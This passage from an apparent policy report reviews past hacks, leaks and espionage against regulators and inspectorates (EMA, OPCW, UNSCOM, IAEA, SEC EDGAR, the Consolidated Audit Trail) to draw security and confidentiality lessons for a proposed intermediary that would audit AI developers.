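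An AI intermediary could have the same problem if a developer tested its safeguards on one version of a model and released another. The intermediary would need fairly detailed records of both versions to notice the difference.

### The intrusion

EMA announced the attack on 9 December 2020. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), issued the same day, said that someone had unlawfully accessed documents from BioNTech and Pfizer's submission on an EMA server. Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* gave the same account. Five days later, Moderna's *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020) disclosed the loss of documents from its discussions with EMA before its formal application. Neither BioNTech nor Moderna reported a break-in to its own systems.

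This was a confirmed correlated loss for the makers of two competing vaccines, whereas the one at Mercor was only suspected.

EMA discovered the intruders after noticing that a staff member had logged in at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). The hackers were using that person's account. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre, summarises the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant's account of how they got in. The hackers sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues, which gave them access to the agency's email traffic. There they found what they needed to pass the second login check.

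The intruders then went unnoticed for more than a month, so they must have been inside by early November. Unlike Deloitte, EMA had a second login check, but this gave little protection once an intruder could read the emails used to set it up.

EMA said the breach was limited to one IT application, which it did not name. Even so, the material that later appeared online included screenshots from several mailboxes. EMA hired an outside security company to help investigate the breach and strengthen its defences.

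Pfizer and BioNTech's notices show that they knew about the breach on 9 December, although according to CCDCOE's summary, EMA informed them only after the leak. They had about three weeks to prepare for the leak. Moderna had a few days less, presumably because EMA was still working out whose documents the hackers had seen.

### The leak and what "manipulated" meant

Stolen files were on hacking forums as early as 31 December 2020, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*. Patnaik and Hordijk (2021), in *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks*, give the date as 13 January 2021. The earlier date is more plausible because the EMA confirmed a leak on 12 January.

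The leak ran to nearly 900 pages, including some 20 email exchanges between EMA officials, reports by EMA scientists, and presentations from Pfizer and BioNTech. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics. Much of the material was EMA's own writing about the companies, which is often easier to use than a company's raw data because the regulator has already picked out the problems.

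The published documents mainly concerned the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, although Moderna documents were stolen too. This may simply be because EMA's review of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was further along. Still, a thief who has files from several competing companies can choose which company to embarrass.

EMA's description of the material changed as its investigation went on.

| Date | What EMA told the public |
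|---|---|
| 9 December 2020 | It had suffered a cyberattack |
| Later in December | Intruders had accessed a limited number of other organisations' documents |
| 12 January 2021 | Some of those documents were on the internet |
| 15 January | The thieves had "manipulated" some of the emails before publishing them |
| 25 January | Individual emails were authentic, but the thieves had selected and combined them and added titles |

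The manipulation EMA described ten days later was closer to misleading editing than to rewriting the emails. The thieves had combined material from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own headings. Patnaik and Hordijk found the files under names such as "Astonishing fraud Evil Pfizer!!"

EMA may have had evidence of worse tampering that it withheld for the police. It refused to give the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money proof of manipulation because of the criminal inquiry, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's briefing from early 2021. But EMA acknowledged to Patnaik and Hordijk that the emails reflected discussions that had taken place. On this evidence, the thieves misled readers mostly with genuine documents.

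### Who did it

The Dutch broadcaster NOS and two German broadcasters reported in December 2020 that a foreign power was probably responsible for the theft. According to Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021), de Volkskrant blamed both a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies on 6 March 2021, citing people close to the investigation.

De Volkskrant described two separate operations. Chinese spies reportedly got in through a German university's systems in the first half of 2020, and Russian agents followed later in the year. The Health Master's *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, a longer version of the Reuters story, notes that Russia has repeatedly denied hacking allegations, China says it opposes all cyberattacks, and EMA would not comment on the culprit. If de Volkskrant's dates are right, the Chinese operation is unlikely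 to be the source of the leak, because the leaked documents date from November.

The circumstantial evidence points weakly towards Russia. Some of the files appeared on RuTor, a Russian forum, but others could have posted them there too. Jean-Michel Doan of the French security company Sekoia told Patnaik and Hordijk that Russian agents had previously stolen and leaked documents in the same way, from the US Democratic Party and the World Anti-Doping Agency. The Dutch analyst thought discrediting public authorities suited a state better than a criminal seeking money. States have also spied on international weapons inspectorates, so it would not be surprising if they had targeted a drug regulator.

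The motive is less clear. De Volkskrant's sources said the alleged Russian hackers mainly wanted to know which countries would buy the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and how much. That information would help a government selling its own vaccine, and damaging a competitor's reputation might help too. But Russia was then planning to apply for EU approval of its Sputnik V vaccine, according to Citeline's *Coronavirus Notebook*, so it also had a reason not to discredit the regulator.

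A state was probably involved, but the specific accusations come from unnamed people speaking to journalists. The Dutch analyst wrote that nobody could yet say with certainty who was responsible and that the police inquiry might settle the question. The inquiry was still open in March 2021.

### What rivals and governments could have learned

The theft of secrets is the best-supported of the possible harms because the companies confirmed it. What anyone did with the secrets is much less clear.

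A rival maker of mRNA vaccines could have learned from the leak that Pfizer had struggled to keep the mRNA intact when it increased production, and that regulators considered this a serious problem. The BMJ asked three companies and several regulators how much intact mRNA they considered acceptable, and none would give a figure. EMA and its American and Canadian counterparts called the information confidential, but the leaked emails showed roughly which levels had worried EMA and which had reassured it.

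There is no public evidence that a competitor or government used the stolen files to make a vaccine, which would also have required factories, materials and experienced staff. Sales information would probably have been easier to use, since a government that knew which countries had ordered too little vaccine could have offered them its own. It is unclear whether the thieves found any such information.

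AI secrets could be worth more to a thief than vaccine secrets, because a company that already has powerful chips and good researchers can try a stolen training method quickly. A vaccine maker that copied Pfizer's process would still have had to test its product on people.

### Public trust

The leak seems to have done little immediate damage to trust in the Netherlands, the only country the briefing covers. The Dutch analyst found that conspiracy theorists and virus sceptics shared the story widely, usually without the documents, and then moved on. Few other people paid attention, and Dutch willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The analyst warned that it was too early to rule out an effect, partly because the thieves had published only some of what they took.

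The authentic parts of the leak caused the most lasting trouble. NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021) quotes an email in which Noel Wathion, EMA's deputy director, warned colleagues of "political fallout" if Europe approved the vaccine much later than Britain and America. In another, an official described the atmosphere of a call with a European commissioner as "rather tense". The Commission denied political interference. Follow the Money could not tell from the documents whether the pressure had affected how long EMA's review took.

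When asked about the pressure, a Commission spokesman stressed that hackers had manipulated some of the documents. He was repeating what EMA had just announced, but the announcement was also convenient for the Commission. Ten days later EMA said the individual emails were authentic.

Of the leaked material, the figures on mRNA integrity stayed in use longest. Researchers were still using them years later in *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a review critical of these vaccines, and in *Reports of Batch-Dependent Suspected Adverse Events of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine*. The figures are real, but the EMA considered the problem they showed to be solved before it recommended the vaccine. According to one of the leaked emails, Pfizer's later batches had about 70–75% intact mRNA.

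Confidentiality made it harder to respond to the figures, because the public had an alarming number, 55%, and no official threshold to compare it with. Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston, told Patnaik and Hordijk that regulators needed to be open about the evidence companies submit and their own detailed assessments. If EMA had published its objections and Pfizer's answers along with its decision, the information about manufacturing in the leaked emails would already have been public.

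### No sign of delay

EMA said repeatedly that the attack had not affected its vaccine timetable, and the dates support this. When Moderna announced in mid-December that its data had been compromised, EMA's scientific committee was due to give its opinion on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 29 December and on Moderna's on 12 January, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine data compromised in EMA hack*. The EU authorised both ahead of schedule, the first on 21 December and the second in early January.

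There is no evidence of delay to the two vaccines, but the dates do not show how much EMA staff time the breach took up. The Commission was pressing for a quick decision, so EMA would probably have met the deadlines even if the investigation had taken people away from other work. Its review of less urgent medicines might have suffered instead.

### Why the companies kept submitting

Vaccine makers continued to send EMA their files. CureVac, a German company, began submitting data on its mRNA vaccine in February 2021, after the leak had become public and EMA had confirmed it.

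The companies had no other way to sell a vaccine throughout the EU. Patnaik and Hordijk note that an EU directive let member states allow the use of unauthorised medicines in an emergency, so a company could in theory have gone to each government separately. But that permission would have been temporary, and the Commission wanted to avoid differing national decisions.

The companies were also in a hurry, unlike the banks that stopped sending files electronically to the OCC. A bank can keep operating while its regulator waits for a document, but a vaccine maker that withheld its manufacturing data would have delayed its own sales during a pandemic, with competitors close behind.

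An AI intermediary would have the same power over developers only if they needed its approval to release a model. Under the September 2026 accord, a developer that stopped sending documents to its auditor would delay the audit but not the launch. Giving the intermediary power to block launches would make developers more likely to keep cooperating after a theft. It would also make the intermediary more attractive to thieves, since its files would reveal which models were about to be released and which had run into problems.

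### Doctored findings about an AI developer

A thief who broke into an AI intermediary could do what the EMA hackers did and publish misleading findings about a developer. Suppose an examiner's notes record that a safeguard against cyberattacks failed its first test and that the developer fixed it a week later. On the day the model was released, the thief could publish only the genuine page recording the failure, under a title about a secret safety failure. The thief could also invent a failed test and mix it with real records to make it believable.

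No such case involving an AI developer has become public, but many people could benefit from one. A competitor might win customers, a trader could bet on a fall in the developer's share price, and a foreign government might want to discredit the company or the system of checks. The Dutch analyst said that people who leak stolen documents often wait until the leak will have the most impact, and expected EMA's coming decision on AstraZeneca's vaccine to offer such a moment. An AI developer's launch date would give leakers a similar opportunity.

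*China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission suspected a China-backed group of an attack that had lasted a month and was still going on. The Commission includes the European AI Office, which can demand technical documents from AI developers under EU law. The first confirmed leak of personal data involved users of EU Academy, a training site, so the report is evidence that attackers are interested in the Commission, but not that AI developers have lost anything.

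An intermediary could guard against forgery by digitally signing each final report, which would let anyone check who issued it and whether it has changed. Signatures would not have helped the EMA much, because its problem was genuine emails taken out of context. To answer such a leak, an intermediary would have to publish more of the record, which its confidentiality duties might forbid. Developers could agree in advance that if part of a document leaks, the intermediary may release the passages needed to put it in context. They could also let it publish the pass mark for each test, so that readers can judge a leaked score against it.

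The intermediary would also have to be careful to identify which leaked files were fake. If it announced only that hackers had "manipulated" some of them, a developer whose model had really failed a test could dismiss the evidence as forged.

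## Chemical and nuclear inspectorates as targets of state intelligence

In April 2018, Dutch officers caught a Russian intelligence team beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its equipment still in the car. The OPCW checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include nearly every country, keep their promise to give up chemical weapons. The evidence against Russia is more direct in this case than in the theft of the European Medicines Agency's files, where it is mostly circumstantial.

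Like rival AI developers, governments accept outside checks because they do not trust one another. But governments have intelligence services, which have tried to break into inspectorates and have used inspections to spy on the inspected country.

### The Russian team in The Hague

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, tried to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague in April 2018. This was a close-access operation, meaning spying that needs physical presence near the target. The officers arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April. Their diplomatic passports had almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The next day they hired a car and scouted the streets around the OPCW while Dutch intelligence watched them. On 13 April they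 parked at the Marriott Hotel next door with the boot facing the OPCW. The Journal reported that the boot held equipment for intercepting the organisation's Wi-Fi traffic and login codes, with an antenna hidden in the back of the car.

Dutch agents stopped the team that day and expelled all four officers. The Dutch civilian intelligence service and its British counterparts helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Onno Eichelsheim, the head of Dutch military intelligence, said the team had not breached the OPCW's security.

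Russia had a strong interest in the OPCW's work that month. The organisation was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Moscow denied any involvement. Six days before the Dutch stopped the team, there was an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, whose government was a Russian ally. The OPCW later investigated that too.

In October 2018 the United States charged seven GRU officers, including the four from The Hague. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, they and their colleagues first sent deceptive emails to collect passwords. If that failed, or if a stolen account could not open the files they wanted, a team travelled to the target, broke in through Wi-Fi and handed the access to colleagues in Russia. The officers' other alleged targets included anti-doping agencies,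 sports federations, the American nuclear company Westinghouse and the team's planned next stop, a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that worked for the OPCW. No court appears to have tested these charges, but data from the equipment in the car showed that it had earlier connected to a Swiss hotel's Wi-Fi on the dates when someone hacked an anti-doping official's laptop there.

Good login security may therefore prompt a state service to send a team, so intermediaries that have it still need to guard against close-access operations. Examiners will also stay in hotels near developers' offices, where the intermediary does not control the Wi-Fi. The planned trip to Spiez suggests that spies who cannot get into the main organization will try its subcontractors.

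Dutch intelligence caught the team, and nothing public suggests that the OPCW had noticed it. In a statement on 4 October, the OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands, which is responsible for protecting the headquarters as its host country. It said Dutch officials had briefed its director-general that day, almost six months after the operation, though they may have told him something earlier. A private auditor has no host government with a similar duty, so it would depend on a security service deciding that its offices were worth watching.

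### A break-in and a leak

In December 2021, the day after the OPCW's annual conference ended, more than 40 demonstrators stormed its building. They got into the secure area, but according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2022), member states' confidential information remained protected. That is not very reassuring, because the demonstrators apparently wanted publicity rather than files. The OPCW set aside €810,000 to start reinforcing the building's weakest points.

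A worse loss seems to have come through a member government. In summer 2018 Jan Marsalek, then a senior executive at the German payments company Wirecard, used classified OPCW papers in meetings, according to City AM's *Wirecard executive ‘touted Russian nerve gas documents’*, which relays the Financial Times. The papers included the formula for Novichok, the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning. Marsalek has since come under suspicion of working for Russia.

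Austrian prosecutors later charged Johannes Peterlik, a former senior foreign ministry official, over OPCW documents. They accused him of requesting a classified report on the Salisbury poisoning "without official necessity" in October 2018 and showing several papers to Egisto Ott, a former intelligence officer (Malay Mail, 2025). A Vienna court acquitted Peterlik in April 2026, and the prosecutors said they would appeal (Euronews, 2026). In May a court convicted Ott of spying for Russia. Murphy (2026) reports that Ott had helped Russia hunt down its opponents and had sold it state laptops and phones at Marsalek's request.

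Marsalek was showing the papers to people in the summer, but Peterlik's alleged request came in October, so either Marsalek had another source or one of the accounts has a date wrong. In any case, an OPCW member government can obtain some of the organisation's classified reports by asking, so a spy who wants one can target the member with the weakest security.

### US intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

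After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid as much as it could, and to find what was hidden, UNSCOM needed aerial photographs and intercepted messages, which a small UN body could not easily produce. The United States could supply both, but it also wanted to weaken Saddam Hussein's government.

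On 6 January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the US had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services. The information reportedly helped the US choose targets for air strikes the previous month. The newspapers' sources were in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

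The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, saying it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. UNSCOM's Australian head, Richard Butler, and his American deputy received the intercepts that concerned weapons, and the US kept the rest. Officials argued that Iraq was to blame because the same units guarded both the president and the weapons. The units did have both roles, which explains why UNSCOM needed to listen to them but not why the US kept material that UNSCOM did not need.

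US officials also played down the value of what they had collected. One senior intelligence official told Time that the information "helped us only moderately", since the US was already spying on Iraq in many other ways. Another asked, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" A state service with a legitimate place in an inspection would probably reason the same way, even if it had not joined to spy.

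A more serious allegation followed in March, when The Washington Post reported that US agents had posed as UN inspectors and spied on Iraq's military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the US had gathered intelligence and insisted that everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, had alleged in February that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992, so UNSCOM may have known about some operations but not others.

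The inspections had already ended by the time these reports appeared. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, had barred the commission's American employees, and had closed a growing number of "presidential sites" to inspectors. Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the air strikes in December, and they never returned.

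UNSCOM's work in Iraq probably ended mainly for reasons other than espionage. Iraq had weapons programmes to conceal and wanted an end to sanctions, and Russia, France and China also wanted the sanctions lifted. But the reports led the US to partly confirm an accusation that had been easy to dismiss, and this made it much harder to send the same inspectors back. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, though Security Council members had been criticising him before the reports. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

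The UN tried to prevent this from happening again. A panel recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible rather than borrowing experts from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. At first, UNMOVIC also could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. The drawback was that the governments that might misuse an inspection also had some of the best experts and equipment.

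The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan could face the same choice. Few people outside the leading developers understand how to test their models, so a new body might well borrow engineers from its founders. The employer of an engineer on loan would have an obvious interest in other developers' files. Borrowed monitoring software would carry a similar risk if its owner received the raw records and the intermediary only a selection.

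### The IAEA's old server and Iran's accusations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, a task known as safeguards. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the agency. The group wanted the scientists to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reports that the details came from an old server that the IAEA had shut down some time before. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) points out that the server still had its data on it.

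Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said he was confident that the hackers had not stolen safeguards information, but acknowledged that the agency did not yet know everything about the incident (AFP's *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked* (2012)). The hackers, Parastoo, later claimed to have confidential files and access to a newer server, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, thought the data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He said the published addresses belonged to people with no role in safeguards, which fits his explanation. Parastoo's Persian name is weak evidence that Iran's government was involved, since anyone could have chosen it.

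In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, directly accused Iran of having collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents several years earlier. The IAEA had told its member states in a confidential report that it had "conclusive evidence", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The agency does not seem to have published that evidence. A country that could read inspectors' files might learn what the inspectors suspected and plan its answers, much as KPMG's staff used the stolen lists of audits to prepare for inspections.

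In the same month, Iran accused the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel, citing a large collection of secret Israeli documents it said it had obtained. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, unnamed Iranian sources told the news agency Fars that the documents showed "complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel", and that Israel had secretly received Iran's classified letters to the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post described the release as an attempt to discredit Grossi while Iran faced condemnation by the IAEA's board. It added that Israel and the US had sometimes considered him too neutral.

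On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. This timing does not prove that Israel used the inspectors' information, because Israel had its own intelligence sources. Even if Israel did have Iran's letters, it could have obtained them by spying on the agency or one of its member states, without Grossi's help.

Iran's mission in Vienna has also complained that Grossi's public remarks about the location of Iran's nuclear material disclosed protected information, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. This complaint is easier to assess than the one about Israel, since anyone can compare his remarks with the agency's confidentiality rules. An AI intermediary whose director gives interviews could easily provoke a similar dispute.

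The accusations continued in November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*. About a week later, Iran told the IAEA that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

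By then the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year. It acknowledged in a confidential June 2026 report that it had no information on the country's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The war explains this better than the argument over leaks does, but the accusation of leaking, true or not, gives Iran another reason to refuse inspectors.

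The IAEA would find it difficult to disprove an accusation that it leaked confidential information, because it sends confidential reports to many governments, and journalists regularly obtain those reports. An AI developer that wanted to avoid a check could make the same accusation against an intermediary. The intermediary could answer more convincingly if it had given copies of its files to nobody else and kept a complete record of who had opened each one.

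### The rules on confidential information

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* governs the records the OPCW keeps. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs for its work. Inspectors must not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

A more detailed policy, which the OPCW (2017) revised after 20 years of use, sets three levels of classification.

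| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to a country, a company or the treaty | Routine confidential letters; general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans; unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples; site plans; customer lists |

The country that supplies a document chooses its classification level. Inspection plans are classified too, and the KPMG case suggests this is wise. The OPCW records each employee who has had access to a confidential item, with the date and time. Copying a Highly Protected document requires either a standing order or the consent of a second, senior person. Where possible, the OPCW also stores information under a code that hides which factory it concerns, much as METR uses animal names for unreleased models.

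The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to that country's confidential information. A country can also refuse a particular inspector. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave, and the director-general can waive a former inspector's legal immunity after a serious breach. The OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff. AI developers would probably want better terms, since punishing an employee would not compensate them for a stolen training method.

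The OPCW keeps its classified files on a separate computer network with no outside connection. For many years governments sent it classified documents by diplomatic pouch, which was slow. In 2014 it introduced an encrypted system for sending them electronically. By April 2026 the OPCW had received 42 of that year's 72 declarations on past activities through this system, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). The system has users in 69 countries and speeds up inspections, but attackers can now also target the computers those governments use to send documents.

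Photographs, plans and other documents that OPCW inspectors need only for inspecting one factory can stay there under lock and key instead of going to the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. Inspectors read them during their visit. Similarly, under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a country can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the country's own premises. The IAEA need not receive a copy, provided that its inspectors can return to examine the information again.

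Both inspectorates also use managed access, which lets the inspected party hide sensitive things unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country may then remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, or ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

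This last duty keeps managed access from becoming an excuse to withhold proof of compliance. Under the same rule, an AI developer could cover the part of a screen that shows its training method, but would still have to prove that its safeguard against cyberattacks had passed the agreed test. However, no country appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against someone determined to cheat.

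### Outside attackers and people placed inside

Some of these protections work well against a team spying from a car park but do little against an inspector who secretly reports to a government.

| Protection | Against an outside attacker | Against a government's people inside |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classified network | Blocks remote and Wi-Fi attacks unless someone carries data across | Weak, because authorised staff can already read the files |
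| Host country's security services | Stopped the Russian team in 2018 | Weak, especially if the host is the one spying |
| Sensitive papers kept at the site | Strong, since headquarters has no copy to steal | Partial, because an inspector can remember what they say |
| Managed access | Strong, since inspectors never see the covered items | Strong for covered items, but inspectors must see something |
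| Notice of new staff, with a right to refuse inspectors | None | Partial, because a country must know whom to suspect |
| Direct employment instead of loans from governments | None | Partial, because a state can still recruit an employee |
| Access records | Useful after a theft | Useful for finding a leaker, and may deter one |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a country examine inspectors' equipment when they arrive. A similar right might have exposed some of the listening devices in Iraq. For the same reason, an AI developer could reasonably ask to examine any software an intermediary wants to run on its systems.

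States can also abuse the right to refuse inspectors. In 2021 and 2022 Syria repeatedly denied a visa to one of the OPCW's leading experts. This prolonged a delay that had begun because Syria would not answer requests for a meeting, and that had reached ten months by March 2022. A developer with an unlimited veto over examiners could delay examinations in the same way, so its contract might allow only a few refusals, or require it to accept a replacement within days.

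None of these measures deals with the OPCW's duty to routinely share each member's declarations with the others, which exists because every member has a right to judge whether the others are complying. A hostile government can therefore learn a good deal through its membership, without breaking in or recruiting anyone. An AI intermediary that shared only its verdicts would avoid this problem, but the other developers would have to trust its judgement, and it would have to keep the evidence in case one of them challenged the result.

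An intermediary based in the United States would probably be better protected against Chinese or Russian spies than one in a country with weaker security services. But a Chinese developer asked to join would remember UNSCOM and want to know whether American agencies could obtain its files. The intermediary's promise not to share them would not be enough if US law could compel it to do so.

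## The Consolidated Audit Trail: the argument over one database of US trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single database of orders and trades in US stocks and listed options. No theft from it appears to have become public, unlike thefts from most of the organisations described so far. But brokers, civil liberties groups and regulators have argued for years about whether so much information should be in one place, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which ordered the database, eventually had some of the most sensitive data removed. A subsidiary of FINRA runs CAT, and FINRA is reportedly the model for the standards authority that three AI developers are planning.

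### What CAT records and who can search it

In the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. In response, the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA in 2012 to build a shared record of trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), according to Gillison, a Reuters reporter. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and CAT began operating in phases in 2020.

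CAT tracks each order from its creation through any routing, change or cancellation to the final trade (SEC, 2026). In 2025 it covered about 4.4 million companies and other legal entities, as well as individual investors. The exchanges and FINRA initially set its budget for that year at about $249 million, according to the SEC.

CAT's users are staff of the SEC, the exchanges, FINRA and the company that operates the system, along with outside contractors. Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* that the system must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once. More than 200 SEC employees had access in 2024. A compliance intermediary for AI developers might have a few dozen examiners, so vetting them and noticing odd searches should be much easier.

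Under the original plan, brokers would also have reported each investor's name, address, date of birth, account number and social security number, which Americans use for tax and often to prove their identity. CAT was always going to store these details separately from the trades, but a thief who got into both parts could have seen what every investor in the country was buying and selling.

### Market oversight, hackers and privacy

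The case for CAT is that it lets regulators track trading across brokers and markets. Before CAT, they had to combine records from many systems, and some of those records were late or incomplete. It was impractical to follow an order that brokers had split up and sent to several markets, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). CAT also lets regulators see when the same person is trading through three different brokers, which someone might do to hide an illegal scheme.

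CAT's records have been used in a prosecution for front-running, which means trading ahead of somebody else's large order for profit. The alleged scheme was worth $47 million, according to Gillison. Officials also used CAT to review the wild trading in GameStop shares in 2021. These cases show that CAT is useful, though regulators might have solved some of them more slowly with the older records.

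The American Securities Association (ASA), which represents brokers and financial advisers, has led the opposition. Its chief executive, Chris Iacovella, called CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to foreign hackers and warrantless government surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). SIFMA, another association of securities firms, has objected for years to collecting investors' personal details.

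Other critics objected mainly to the surveillance. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorised CAT. In a statement that appears in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce wanted the agency to consider people's right to "participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

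Removing names addresses the fear of hackers much more than the fear of surveillance. A thief who steals trades without names learns less about individuals, but a regulator can still ask a broker who placed an order. AI developers will probably be divided in the same way. Some will mainly fear a break-in at the intermediary, while others will worry about what the intermediary, or a government behind it, might do with the information, and better security would not reassure them.

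Brokers also had a financial reason to dislike CAT, because they were paying for much of it. This does not make their security argument wrong, but it helps explain why they pursued it for so long.

### The theft from EDGAR

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC system through which public companies file their reports. They took thousands of test filings, which companies upload to check that a real filing will go through. About 157 of these contained earnings announcements, according to PYMNTS's *Ukraine Hacker, Others Charged In Hacking SEC’s EDGAR Database*.

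The thieves passed the filings to traders, who bought and sold shares before the news became public. On 19 May 2016, for example, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the hackers stole it six minutes later, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted*. The trading continued until October and made $4.14 million in illegal profits, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Traders, Ukrainian Hackers with Stealing SEC Filings on Corporations* (2019) reports.

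The SEC did not disclose the hack until September 2017, when it realised that someone might have traded on the stolen data, according to *U.S. Brings Multiple Charges over 2016 SEC Data Hack* (Laursen, 2019). In January 2019 federal prosecutors charged two Ukrainian men, and the SEC sued nine people and companies. The SEC (2019) said that the hacker had earlier helped steal unpublished announcements from newswire services. He had apparently moved from the newswires to the SEC, both of which held news from many companies.

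Companies could have avoided much of this loss, even without better security, by testing the filing system with invented figures. An AI intermediary should expect the same carelessness from its clients. A developer checking whether an upload works may well send a real report of a model's test results, and if the model is unreleased, those results could be worth money to a share trader within minutes.

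The disclosure came about two months before the exchanges were due to start sending data to CAT. It gave critics an obvious argument, because the agency that had ordered the new database had failed to protect its own filing system. It is harder to show that the hack changed CAT's design. The SEC attributes the first large change, in 2020, to concerns raised by the exchanges, brokers and others in the industry, so the EDGAR hack was probably one influence among several.

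### How CAT came to hold less

The SEC reduced the personal information in CAT in three steps.

| Information about investors | Original plan | From March 2020 | From February 2025 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | Required | Replaced by a code | Replaced by a code | Replaced by a code |
| Account numbers | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
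| Date of birth | Full date | Year only | Not required for most Americans | Not required |
| Names and addresses | Required | Required | Not required for most Americans | Not required |
| Companies' tax numbers | Required | Required | Required | Replaced by a code |
| Orders and trades | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The February 2025 exemption covered people with a US social security or taxpayer number. The SEC explained that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get a name fairly efficiently by asking the broker. The January 2026 order extended the change to foreigners and companies and made it permanent. It also required CAT's operator to delete the personal details it already had, since those could still be stolen.

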